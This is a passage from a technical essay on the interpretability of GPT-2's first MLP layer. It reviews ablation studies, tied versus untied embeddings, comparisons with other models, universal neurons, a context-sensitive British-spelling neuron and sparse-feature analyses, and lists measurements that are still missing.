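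A high share wouldn't prove that MLP0 ignores phrases, because a table can capture the effects of the most common ones. The invented "New York" neuron added 5.86 to a "city" coordinate after "New York" and −0.14 after "Duke of York". If 80 percent of the occurrences of "York" follow "New" and the rest follow "Duke of", the table entry is 0.8 × 5.86 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 4.66. That is close to the correct value for "New York" but far too high for "Duke of York". The average loss might barely rise, since the table fails only on the less common uses. One would therefore have to look separately at tokens that occur in many different phrases, and at unusual uses of tokens that nearly always occur in the same phrase.

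A low share could mislead as well, unless the experimenter deals with a few complications:

- MLP0's output also depends on position, above all at the first one, where it helps to create the attention sink. The experiment should leave the first position alone. Elsewhere one could add a second table, with the average deviation at each position, so that a failure couldn't be due to position alone.
- Many tokens are rare, and an average over three or four occurrences is unreliable. The loss on common tokens should be reported separately.
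- An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical one of them, so one should hold LayerNorm's denominators at their normal values.

Another useful test would replace MLP0's output at each position with its output for the same token in another text. This keeps the vectors at a realistic length, but gives later blocks information from the wrong context instead of an average over contexts. If this also did little harm, MLP0 could be storing hardly any memory of phrases.

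No one seems to have published the table test for MLP0. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) asks a related question about GPT-2 Medium, namely at which positions a linear map can replace an MLP. Thirteen features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in layer 1. This result doesn't rule out a table, because those features describe broad types of token and don't identify individual ones. The study also measures where nonlinearity is needed, not whether the MLP uses context, and a linear map can depend on context too.

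The nearest relative is a method that Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, developed for a different purpose. They noticed that many features in sparse autoencoders did little more than represent common tokens. They therefore added a table with one learned vector per token to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal state, and left the features to represent the rest:

rebuilt state = table entry for the current token + sum of active features + constant

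In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, sparse autoencoders with the table matched the quality of ordinary ones while using about 25 percent fewer active features. The table also helped in every layer tested, from 5 to 11. Much of the residual stream therefore remains predictable from the current token even after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. But we can't infer much about any one MLP from this result, because the stream contains the token's original embedding and the outputs of many blocks, and the autoencoder's features can make up for whatever the table lacks.

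The method could be applied directly to MLP0's output. Running GPT-2 with only the table part would be close to the test described above, except for how the table is computed. Adding the features back one at a time would then show which contexts MLP0 responds to and how much each improves the model's predictions.

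## Does the design of GPT-2 cause the effect?

If MLP0 matters because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, a model with separate ones should depend much less on its first MLP. The available comparisons test this only roughly, because the models differ from GPT-2 in several other ways.

### Pythia and GPT-Neo

Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding tables, yet deleting its first layer is still catastrophic. A model can therefore depend heavily on its first layer without tied embeddings. Pythia's first MLP also never receives context, so this dependence doesn't require a first MLP that recognises phrases.

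Neither conclusion transfers directly to MLP0 in GPT-2. Deleting Pythia's first layer removes an attention block as well as an MLP, and the attention block could account for most of the damage. Even if the MLP were responsible, tying could still make the effect larger in GPT-2, or the two models could need their first MLPs for different reasons. GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's earlier replication of GPT-3, is closer to GPT-2 in design:

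| | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding tables | One, tied | One, tied | Two |
| Order within a layer | Attention, then MLP | Attention, then MLP | Both at once |
| Position | Learned vectors | Learned vectors | Rotary encoding |
| Dropout in training | Yes | Probably not | No |

Pythia encodes position inside its attention blocks, so its first MLP receives only the token embedding. A table of that MLP's output for each token could replace the MLP without changing any prediction. Putting what the later layers need straight into the embedding table, however, would also change the input to attention block 0. If eᵢ is the embedding and mᵢ is the MLP's output, attention block 0 receives eᵢ, while later blocks receive eᵢ + mᵢ plus the attention output. The MLP therefore lets the model represent a token differently in the first attention block than in later ones. GPT-2 could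 benefit from the same separation even if its embeddings weren't tied.

An untied input table may also be a poor input early in training, though for a different reason from a tied one. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input and output vectors in the untied OLMo-1B with their random starting values. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity was about 0.56 for the output vectors but 0.87 for the input vectors, which had barely moved. A nearly random vector can identify a token, but it doesn't place words with similar meanings near one another. The first layer may learn to add this information about meaning, and later layers would then develop around its output. By the end of training, the input vectors of Pythia-1B had moved much further, to a similarity of 0.32.

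GPT-Neo's embedding table is also tied to its unembedding, but its embeddings are distributed very differently from GPT-2's. In an online exchange with Neel Nanda, Aryaman Arora reported that pairs of embeddings in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo have an average cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Nanda found that all the GPT-Neo embeddings share a large constant offset. Their average length is 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine similarity, which he measured as 0.93, to 0.0024.

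Write each embedding as eᵢ = c + dᵢ, where c is the offset and dᵢ is specific to the token. Nanda's figures imply that dᵢ is typically only about √(11.4² − 11²) ≈ 3 long. If GPT-Neo had no layers and no LayerNorm, the score of token j after token i would be

eᵢ · eⱼ = (c · c + dᵢ · c) + c · dⱼ + dᵢ · dⱼ

The part in brackets is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The last term favours repetition, but it adds only about 9 to a typical token's score when that token is the input. c · dⱼ can easily be larger, since it equals 11 when dⱼ extends 1 unit along c. It doesn't depend on the token just read, so one token can have the highest score after every input. Arora observed this in GPT-Neo, where the top output was always the token with the longest vector. In GPT-2, the top output was nearly always the input token.

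Tied embeddings therefore don't have to pull a model towards repeating the current token as strongly as GPT-2's do, although the scores remain symmetric apart from each token's baseline. Nobody in the exchange reported ablating GPT-Neo's first MLP. If ablating it did little damage, the cause in GPT-2 might be the particular shape of its embedding table rather than tying itself.

Lopardo and colleagues found that a learned linear translation from the first layers of OLMo-1B to the final prediction was less accurate in the tied version than in the untied one. The gap was much larger in their other pairs of tied and untied models. At the input, the translated prediction differed from the final one by about 17 bits in the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and 7 in the untied Pythia-2.8B, and by about 25 bits in the tied Qwen3-4B and 12 in the untied Qwen3-8B.

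The figures for the two tied models are suspiciously high. On the usual definition of KL divergence, a translation that ignored its input and gave every token the same probability would be at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits, from GPT-Neo's prediction, so a translation that is 25 bits off is worse than a uniform guess. The translations had probably not finished training, so part of the gap may reflect slow training. A large shared offset in the embeddings could slow training without making the embeddings any less informative.

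### Newer models and a separate route for the embedding

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among current models that tie their embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't. Llama2-7B also has separate input and output embeddings. When Busigin and Pinter zeroed only its first MLP, the model's ability to join word pieces suffered only about as much as when they zeroed the next one. We would expect this if untied models depend less on the first MLP, although the test covers one narrow ability.

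For Qwen, the evidence comes from a model with an unusual design called Attention Residuals. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced it in *Attention Residuals* (2026). In GPT-2, every block receives the plain sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. With Attention Residuals, each block instead receives a weighted average:

input to block l = α₀ · e + α₁ · f₁ + … + αₗ₋₁ · fₗ₋₁

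Here e is the embedding and f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs of earlier blocks. To calculate the weights, the model takes the dot product of each earlier output, scaled to a standard length, with block l's learned vector, then applies a softmax so that the weights sum to 1. The weights can therefore change from token to token, and a block can weight the embedding more or less heavily than recent outputs.

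Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory in a large model. Block Attention Residuals reduces this by dividing the layers into about eight groups and adding up the outputs within each group. An MLP then draws its input from the embedding, the sums from finished groups and a running sum for the current group. The embedding always stays a separate source, so an experimenter can block its route into any set of MLPs and leave its other routes open.

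In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) did this with a 28-layer Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, trained with Block Attention Residuals from the start. Each of the 200 test prompts paired a few names with words, and the model scored four possible answers for the word that went with one of the names. To block a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so they again summed to 1. The table gives the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

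| Blocked route | Layers 0 to 8 | Layers 9 to 17 | Layers 18 to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to MLPs | 6.381 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Embedding to attention blocks | 0.140 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Current state to MLPs | 1.122 | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Current state to attention blocks | 2.321 | −0.120 | 0.085 |

A drop of 6.381 makes the correct answer about 590 times less probable. Nearly all the effect of the embedding's separate route passes through the early MLPs, even though MLPs give the embedding an average weight of only 0.228, compared with 0.603 for the current state.

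This is good evidence that early MLPs in this model convert token embeddings into something the task needs. But "early" covers nine MLPs, and Javadov changed their inputs instead of removing their outputs. The result also seems to conflict with McDougall and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small loses nothing on average when they delete the embedding after layer 0. If most of the 6.381 came from MLP0, the two findings would agree, because McDougall and colleagues let MLP0 receive the embedding before deleting it. If it came from MLPs 1 to 8, the Qwen3 model would use its embeddings in later layers than GPT-2 does. Blocking the route one layer at a time would distinguish these cases.

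Attention Residuals may encourage a model to keep drawing on the embedding. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) found that the blocks of an open model of the same type and size concentrate their weight on a few sources. On average, the most heavily weighted source received 0.643 of the weight, compared with the 0.245 it would have received under equal weights. One of the favoured sources was a fixed early representation, which the paper compares to an attention sink.

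Javadov also ran the tests on an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. He loaded it into the same code with fixed weights that put 84 percent on the current state, which for this model is approximately the usual residual stream. Removing that state from the input to the early MLPs lowered the log-probability by 7.367, while removing it from the input to the middle or late MLPs lowered it by about 0.3.

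That looks like the GPT-2 pattern in a modern model, but the test removes more information from MLPs 1 to 3 than from later MLPs. In layers 0 to 3, the only other source of input is the raw embedding, so MLPs 1 to 3 lose everything that earlier layers computed. Later MLPs can still receive much of it through the sums from finished groups. MLP0 keeps the embedding and loses only what attention block 0 added, so this result can't show how much the model needs MLP0's output.

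### Training a model without its first MLPs

An ablation measures how much a finished model depends on a component. It doesn't show that a model needs such a component in order to learn. Write L(θ) for the loss of a model with weights θ, and L₋₀(θ) for its loss without MLP0. If θ* is the set of weights that training found, the two quantities are

dependence of the trained model = L₋₀(θ*) − L(θ*)

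cost to training = min L₋₀(θ) − min L(θ)

where each minimum is over all possible weights. If training finds the best weights in both cases, the second quantity can't be larger than the first, because a model trained without MLP0 could always use the remaining weights in θ*. It could be far smaller if other blocks can learn to do the same work.

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (COLM 2025) measured something close to the second quantity in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models from scratch, removing the MLPs from some layers and widening the rest to keep the total number of parameters the same. The remaining MLPs occupied 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the layers, at the start, middle or end of the model. Every layer kept its attention block.

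The models had 12 layers and 285 million parameters, or 24 or 40 layers and 570 million parameters. Ikeda and colleagues then tried the 70 percent placements in a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. The percentages below are improvements over a standard model of the same size, averaged across several language tests.

| Model | MLPs in the middle 70% of layers | Early layers without an MLP in that design | Best placement tried |
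|---|---|---|---|
| 285M, 12 layers | +3.78% | 0 and 1 | Last 90%, +4.72% |
| 570M, 24 layers | +1.81% | 0 to 3 | Middle 70%, +1.81% |
| 570M, 40 layers | +3.36% | 0 to 5 | First 90%, +3.41% |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | +1.29% | 0 to 5 | Middle 70%, +1.29% |

The middle 70 percent was the most consistent choice. The best 12-layer model lacked only the first two MLPs, the two we might have expected to be hardest to replace. The placement rules imply that the five best designs at 12 layers and the five best at 24 layers all lacked MLP0. The 40-layer results are less clear, since three of the five best designs with 570 million parameters included MLP0.

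Two of the 12-layer designs allow a more direct comparison because they differ only in whether MLP10 or MLP0 is missing. The design with MLPs in the first 90 percent of layers lacks MLPs 10 and 11, while the one with MLPs in the middle 90 percent lacks MLPs 0 and 11. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, the model without MLP10 improved on the standard model by 0.23 percent and the one without MLP0 by 1.94 percent. Differences this small could partly be due to chance in training, but they give no sign that learning requires MLP0 more than MLP10.

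Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer's MLP, and the first and last layers scored below average. The score is a rough guide because it divides the loss in performance equally among the MLPs missing from a model. If a model without its first 20 MLPs did 2.04 percent worse, each would receive 0.102, even if one of them caused the whole drop.

These results don't contradict the ablations of GPT-2, because its later layers were trained to use MLP0's output and weren't retrained after researchers removed it. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model must first process each embedding with an MLP. In the best 1.2-billion-parameter model, seven attention blocks run before the first MLP. A head that attends only to its own position applies just a linear map to its normalised input, so the more flexible, nonlinear processing of tokens can happen later.

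A later MLP may take over MLP0's role in a model trained without its earliest MLPs. In a 12-layer model without MLPs in layers 0 and 1, the first MLP is in layer 2. Ablating each remaining MLP after training would show whether the layer 2 MLP had become as critical as MLP0 is in GPT-2. If so, whichever MLP comes first would have the large effect. Ikeda and colleagues' models use different MLPs and position encoding from GPT-2, so leaving out early MLPs might harm GPT-2 more.

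### Models with added lookup tables

Some recent models have separate tables for words and phrases. If early MLPs normally store phrases, such a table should store some of those phrases instead. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such table, called Engram.

At "York" in "New York", Engram looks up the two-token phrase that ends there, along with longer phrases up to a set length. A hash function turns each phrase into a row number in a table of learned vectors. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses several hash functions and joins the vectors they retrieve into one memory vector, from which it computes a key k and a value v. It then compares the key with the current state h of the residual stream:

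gate = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, RMSNorm scales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies v by the gate, mixes in retrieved values from a few nearby positions and adds the result to the stream. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the table adds little.

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP parameters for each token. They moved some of the unused parameters into Engram's tables, keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, moving roughly 20 percent of them lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving much more raised the loss again. At 27 billion parameters, the version with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU,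 a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

They conclude that Engram removes the need for early layers to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. They base this on two analyses, one that converts intermediate states into token predictions and one that measures how similar representations are across layers. They also report that the model predicts text better when the tables are near the start. But putting them in the very first layer has drawbacks, because the gate needs a state that already contains context and the computer needs time to fetch the rows from slower memory. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the tables are in blocks 2 and 15 of both the 27-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

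This supports the broader claim that early layers help assemble phrases, but it is weak evidence about MLP0. Engram's shortest entries have two tokens, so the model still relies on its embeddings and first layers to represent single tokens. Ablating each MLP in the 27-billion-parameter model and its matched baseline would be more informative. If Engram made the other early MLPs easier to remove but MLP0 remained critical, phrase storage would be a poor explanation for MLP0's effect.

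Other developers are adding similar tables to their models. *NGM* (2026) lists several examples, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and proposes a version that builds phrase vectors from a model's existing token embeddings without further training. These projects aim to improve the models, and a gain in performance doesn't show which MLP would do the table's job if the table weren't there.

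### Training the same model with and without tied embeddings

To isolate the effect of tying, one would train GPT-2 small twice on the same data in the same order, once with a shared table for embedding and unembedding and once with separate tables, and repeat this from several random starting points. One would then apply optimal ablation to each MLP in turn, at every position except the first, and measure the rise in loss, Dₖ, for MLPk. If tying causes the effect, D₀ should be many times D₁ in the tied models but much closer to D₁ in the untied ones. If the ratio were about the same in both, some other feature of the model would have to explain the effect.

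The second table would add about 38.6 million parameters (50,257 × 768) to a model with 124 million. A third version could help separate the effect of those parameters from that of tying. It would keep one table but multiply each embedding by a learned 768 × 768 matrix before the first layer. This would add only about 0.6 million parameters and would let the model break the symmetry between input and output without an MLP. If this version shrank D₀ as much as a second table did, the symmetry would be the likely cause. Training tied and untied versions that run attention and MLPs in parallel would also separate the effect of tying from that of the parallel layout, the other main difference between GPT-2 and Pythia.

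No published study appears to have trained such a matched pair and ablated it layer by layer. Lopardo and colleagues came closest with OLMo-1B, but they compared the embedding tables and the predictions available at each layer and did not remove any layers. The tied and untied OLMo-1B models are both public, so anyone could ablate their MLPs without training a new model. A difference between them would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the two models were trained on different versions of their dataset.

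## What do the neurons of the first MLP compute?

Ablating the MLPs of tied and untied models could show which design choice makes MLP0 so important, but not what its 3,072 neurons do. A full explanation would cover which inputs activate each neuron, what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and which later components use that addition. It would also need evidence that these facts explain the damage from ablation. One could test this by letting the explained neurons work normally and fixing the rest at their average activations. As with the lookup table, one would then measure how much of the rise in loss from holding MLP0's output constant disappears.

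A hundred neurons with clear meanings might account for nearly all of the first MLP's causal effect or almost none of it. Researchers have partly explained these neurons in GPT-2, mostly by describing what activates them.

### Neurons that recur in retrained copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that develop regardless of a model's initial random weights. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different initial weights. For every neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy of the same size, measured on activations over 100 million tokens. Some correlation will arise by chance among so many candidates, so they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons. They call a neuron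 universal if the difference, averaged over the other four copies, exceeds 0.5.

By this standard, 4.16 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small (about 1,500 of 36,864) are universal, compared with 1.23 percent in GPT-2 medium. Most of these universal neurons have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another when the text is medical. A letter neuron in MLP0 could work without attention, but a comma neuron there would depend on attention block 0 for information about the previous token.

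Universal neurons tend to have large weights and large negative biases, so they are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The inputs to most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, from which we can infer little about what those neurons detect.

Universal neurons may matter a great deal in the first layer. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five retrained copies of GPT-2 small through training. Three-quarters of the way through, 5.71 percent of neurons were universal. When the researchers zeroed the universal neurons of one layer at a time, loss and KL divergence rose far more for the first layer than for any deeper one. The unusual importance of the first MLP is therefore probably not specific to the weights OpenAI released.

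Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons hardly changes the predictions. This is hard to believe if they did zero all of them. Non-universal neurons make up about 95 percent of the total, so zeroing them should do nearly as much harm as removing all 12 MLPs, and Wang and colleagues found that knocking out just 11 MLPs made GPT-2 small favour the wrong name. Perhaps Nandan and colleagues zeroed only about as many non-universal neurons as there are universal ones. That would be a reasonable control, but it wouldn't show that GPT-2 can do without all its non-universal neurons.

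The first-layer result could also have a simpler cause. The first MLP might contain more universal neurons than other MLPs, or its universal neurons might add longer vectors to the residual stream. Zero ablation is less of a worry here than for a whole MLP, because a neuron that is usually inactive has an average output close to zero, so zeroing it removes little that later blocks could depend on as a constant.

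### How much of a neuron's input comes from the current token

Knittel and Pfister tested which earlier components determine a neuron's activation in all four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Let w be the neuron's input weights, c the activation of an earlier component, u the vector that component adds to the stream per unit of activation, and Z LayerNorm's denominator. They scored the component's relevance to the neuron as

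(w · u)² × variance of c/Z

A component scores highly only if its vector aligns with the neuron's weights and its activation varies. In a made-up example, a dot product of 2 and a variance of 0.01 give a relevance of 0.04, while a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 4 give 1.

They then kept the highest-ranked components at their real values, replaced the others with their averages, and recalculated the neuron's input. They always kept the token embedding and, in GPT-2, the position vector. In most layers, keeping 5 percent of the components was enough to distinguish well between tokens that activate a neuron and tokens that don't. In the first layer, the recalculated input remained close to the real one even when they kept only 1 percent. For a neuron in MLP0 of GPT-2 small, the components are the 768 dimensions of attention block 0's output, so 1 percent is about eight.

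The activation of a typical neuron in MLP0 therefore depends mainly on the current token and its position. This is more direct evidence about GPT-2's use of context than the Llama2-7B experiments, and it favours the first view, that MLP0 completes the token embedding. But the result is an average over the layer's neurons, so a few hundred of them could still depend heavily on context. The test also compares activations, and even small errors in these could significantly affect later layers.

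Knittel and Pfister measured perplexity when they applied the method to every MLP at once. It changed little at first, but rose faster once they kept less than 5 to 10 percent of the components in GPT-2 Small and Medium, or about 15 percent in Large and XL. We can't tell from this run how much of the increase came from errors in MLP0.

The same scores could show which later neurons use MLP0's output. Neurons generally depended most on the layers just before them, and in GPT-2 the lower layers had a more local influence than the upper ones. The whole network could still get a token's identity from MLP0 if MLP0 spreads that identity across many neurons, because each neuron could have low relevance even if together they were indispensable. One test would be to replace all of MLP0's terms in later neurons' inputs with averages and leave everything else unchanged.

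### What attention block 0 passes on

One attempt to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small by hand, mostly from its weights, went through the embeddings and attention block 0 but stopped just before MLP0. It sorted most of the block's 12 heads into three groups:

- Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend to earlier pieces of an unfinished word. Head 6 seems to do something similar for foreign names and code.
- Heads 1, 5 and 10 attend to earlier copies of the current token or to very similar tokens.
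- Heads 0, 2 and 8 attend to words that clarify the context. For example, "Aber" could begin "Abercrombie", a clothing company, or "Aberforth", a character in the Harry Potter books, and other words in the text can show which is more likely.

Head 9 seems to attend to words that are related to the current one but not too similar, and head 11 had no clear pattern. These interpretations rest on attention scores that only approximate the effect of LayerNorm, and no ablation tests them. If they are right, MLP0 receives the information it needs to join the pieces of a word, because heads 3, 4 and 7 can bring an earlier piece to the current position. This analysis didn't examine whether MLP0's neurons combine the pieces.

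The same work includes a small experiment on tied embeddings. Most of the information in GPT-2's position vectors is in about 60 of the 768 coordinates. Deleting the token embeddings' entries in the 30 or so most positional coordinates lowered the loss when the entries were deleted from the input table but kept in the output table. Training couldn't have made this change, because GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output. So tying does make the embeddings a slightly worse input, as the first view assumes, but here the harm comes from tokens interfering with positions rather than from the pull towards repeating the current token.

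### A neuron for British spelling

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) provides the best-documented example of an MLP0 neuron that uses context. The method relies on heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text and whose scores depend only weakly on the words. For such a head, the softmax denominator is nearly constant within a given kind of text, so the head's output is close to a weighted sum in which each word contributes separately.

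Gibson combined six of these heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) and approximated their joint contribution to the input of neuron j as

Σᵢ posᵢ · contribution(j, xᵢ)

Here posᵢ is the share of attention that position i would get if every token were the same, and contribution(j, xᵢ) is how much the token at that position raises or lowers the neuron's input. The calculation uses the model's weights and one ordinary text, which supplies the denominators. Separating position from content typically moves about 5 percent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. This should matter little for a neuron whose input depends on many words.

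Gibson searched for context neurons by fixing the current token as "the", placing it in the middle of the context window, and selecting at least 100 neurons for which some tokens made large contributions. One of them, neuron 704, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "UK", "favour", "centre", "programme" and "NHS", and those that lower it most include "program", "favor", "center" and "Texas". Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" also raise it, presumably because the tokenizer is more likely to split "recognise" and "emphasise" than the American spellings. Since the heads spread their attention over hundreds of positions, a single "colour" barely changes the neuron's input, but the effects of British spellings throughout an article add up.

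Neuron 704 doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two views. It adds information that the current token doesn't contain, so it does more than complete an embedding, and it responds to a property of the whole text rather than to a stored phrase. It is consistent with the finding that most activations in MLP0 depend on the token and its position, because 100 neurons are only about 3 percent of the MLP. But Gibson chose the threshold to yield at least 100 neurons, so that number doesn't show how common such neurons are.

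We can say what it would take to follow neuron 704 from its input to its later use:

1. Run GPT-2 on British and American articles and record the neuron's activation. The six heads supply only part of its input, and the current token, the position and the bias also affect whether it is active.
2. Multiply the neuron's output vector by the output table, to see whether it directly raises the score of "colour" relative to "color".
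3. Find the later heads and neurons whose activity changes when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average.
4. Measure how much that replacement changes the probability of British spellings in British text.

Gibson documents what drives the neuron's input, but none of the studies discussed here completes the remaining steps for this or any other neuron in MLP0.

### Why a large weight may do nothing

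Looking for later neurons whose input weights align with neuron 704's output vector can't replace the third step, because some large alignments have no function. GPT-2 small has 33,792 neurons after MLP0, each with a 768-dimensional input vector. If these vectors pointed in random directions, their cosine similarity with any given output vector would typically be about 0.04 in size, but the best match would reach about 0.15 by chance.

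Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such accidental connections in a model with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no LayerNorm. They trained a transcoder, a sparse replacement for an MLP, on the model's only MLP and calculated the direct weight between every pair of tokens, positions, features and output scores. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

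In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct output weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. The model has to fit many connections through a stream of only 256 dimensions, so improving one connection can create another that is useless or harmful.

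To identify these weights, they measured each weight's effect on the model's predictions. A weight's effectiveness is half the variance of the amounts it adds to the output scores, calculated using the model's output probabilities and averaged over the training text. As an invented example, suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.000045 and the second 0.105, more than 2,000 times as much, because the first token is still very unlikely after its score increases. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

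They also measured each weight's helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The remaining weights are still far too many for a person to read, since nearly half of a random sample of all weights were helpful on average. MLP0 in GPT-2 small has more parameters than this entire model, so describing it completely, weight by weight, may not be practical.

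This calls for caution about every result that comes from GPT-2's weights alone, including the heads sorted by hand and the word lists for neuron 704. These lists are convincing because so many of the words share an obvious theme, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A single strong connection between that neuron and a later one would be much weaker evidence.

### Sparse features instead of neurons

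Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often describe activations with a larger set of features instead. A sparse autoencoder does this for a vector at one point in the model. A transcoder, which Knittel and Pfister credit to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, instead imitates the whole MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output as

output ≈ Σₖ fₖ(x) · dₖ + constant

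where fₖ is the activation of feature k and dₖ is the fixed vector that the feature adds. Training penalises both prediction errors and the total activation, so only a few features are active at once. This suits the question about MLP0 better than an autoencoder does, because it links what activates a feature to what the feature adds. To know how much of the ablation effect such features explain, one would have to run GPT-2 with the transcoder in place of MLP0 and measure the loss. None of the work discussed here gives that figure.

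Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features of language models, lists a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for MLP0's output in GPT-2 small. A test could use this autoencoder.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to just one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". They examined 3.9 million features of the residual stream in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 364 features met their main criteria, which exclude fragments of words, and 331 of those were in layer 0.

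MLP0 probably doesn't produce the layer 0 features, although their label seems to suggest that it does. Neuronpedia shows that the layer 2 autoencoder from the same set describes the stream before layer 2 runs. If the labels are consistent, the layer 0 features describe the token embeddings and position vectors before any block adds to them. Any change in the features between layer 0 and layer 1 is then the combined effect of attention block 0 and MLP0.

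Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of the features' output vectors in neighbouring layers. A score of 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In GPT-2 small, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, but above 0.9 from then on. Gemma-2-2B had a similarly low first score (0.23), but its later scores were also fairly low, averaging 0.51 from layer 5 onwards. So GPT-2's first layer reorganises the residual stream far more than its later layers do. We would expect this if layer 0 converts the embeddings into a form that the rest of the network uses, although the comparison can't separate the MLP's effect from the attention block's.

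Cho and colleagues tested whether the features matter by subtracting one at a time from the stream and measuring the change in the score of the feature's own token. The score fell more than it did for control features in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. GPT-2 small was not among the seven, but they tested 220 of its features at a single layer and found a clear effect there too.

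In Gemma-2-2B, deleting a late feature lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting an early one. But in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, deleting an early feature caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers between it and the output as deleting a late one. This fits the idea that early components act mostly through later ones, though the total could also be larger because early features have more layers after them.

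"Causally necessary" is too strong a description of these results, because a test of necessity would have to measure the loss. The researchers instead measured the score of a token at positions where that token had just occurred, so a lower score means that the model became less likely to repeat it. Repeating the last token is rarely correct, so some deletions may have improved the predictions. When McDougall and colleagues removed the entire token embedding after layer 0 of GPT-2 small, they must also have removed a direct contribution to the current token's score, but the loss did not rise.

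The results also depended on the autoencoder. In Gemma-3-1B, the token's rank among the possible outputs, measured from the residual stream in the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 91 percent of features from one family of autoencoders and 68 percent from another. A claim about MLP0's features would therefore be much more reliable if it held for two autoencoders trained in different ways.

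### Claims that still need a measurement

| Claim about MLP0 | Missing measurement |
|---|---|
| A small group of universal neurons causes most of its effect | The rise in loss from mean-ablating that group, compared with equally large groups of other neurons that add vectors of similar length |
| Neuron 704 helps GPT-2 continue in British spelling | The change in the probabilities of "colour" and "color" in British and American text when the neuron is fixed at its average |
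| Its neurons join the pieces of split words | The rise in loss just after the last piece of a split word when MLP0 no longer receives the output of heads 3, 4 and 7 |
| Later neurons get the token's identity from it | The rise in loss when later neurons receive MLP0's average output but everything else as normal |
| A few thousand sparse features can describe what it does | The loss with a transcoder in place of MLP0, compared with the loss when its output is constant |
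| GPT-2 needs its single-token features | The rise in loss, not the change in the token's own score, when one deletes such features from MLP0's output |
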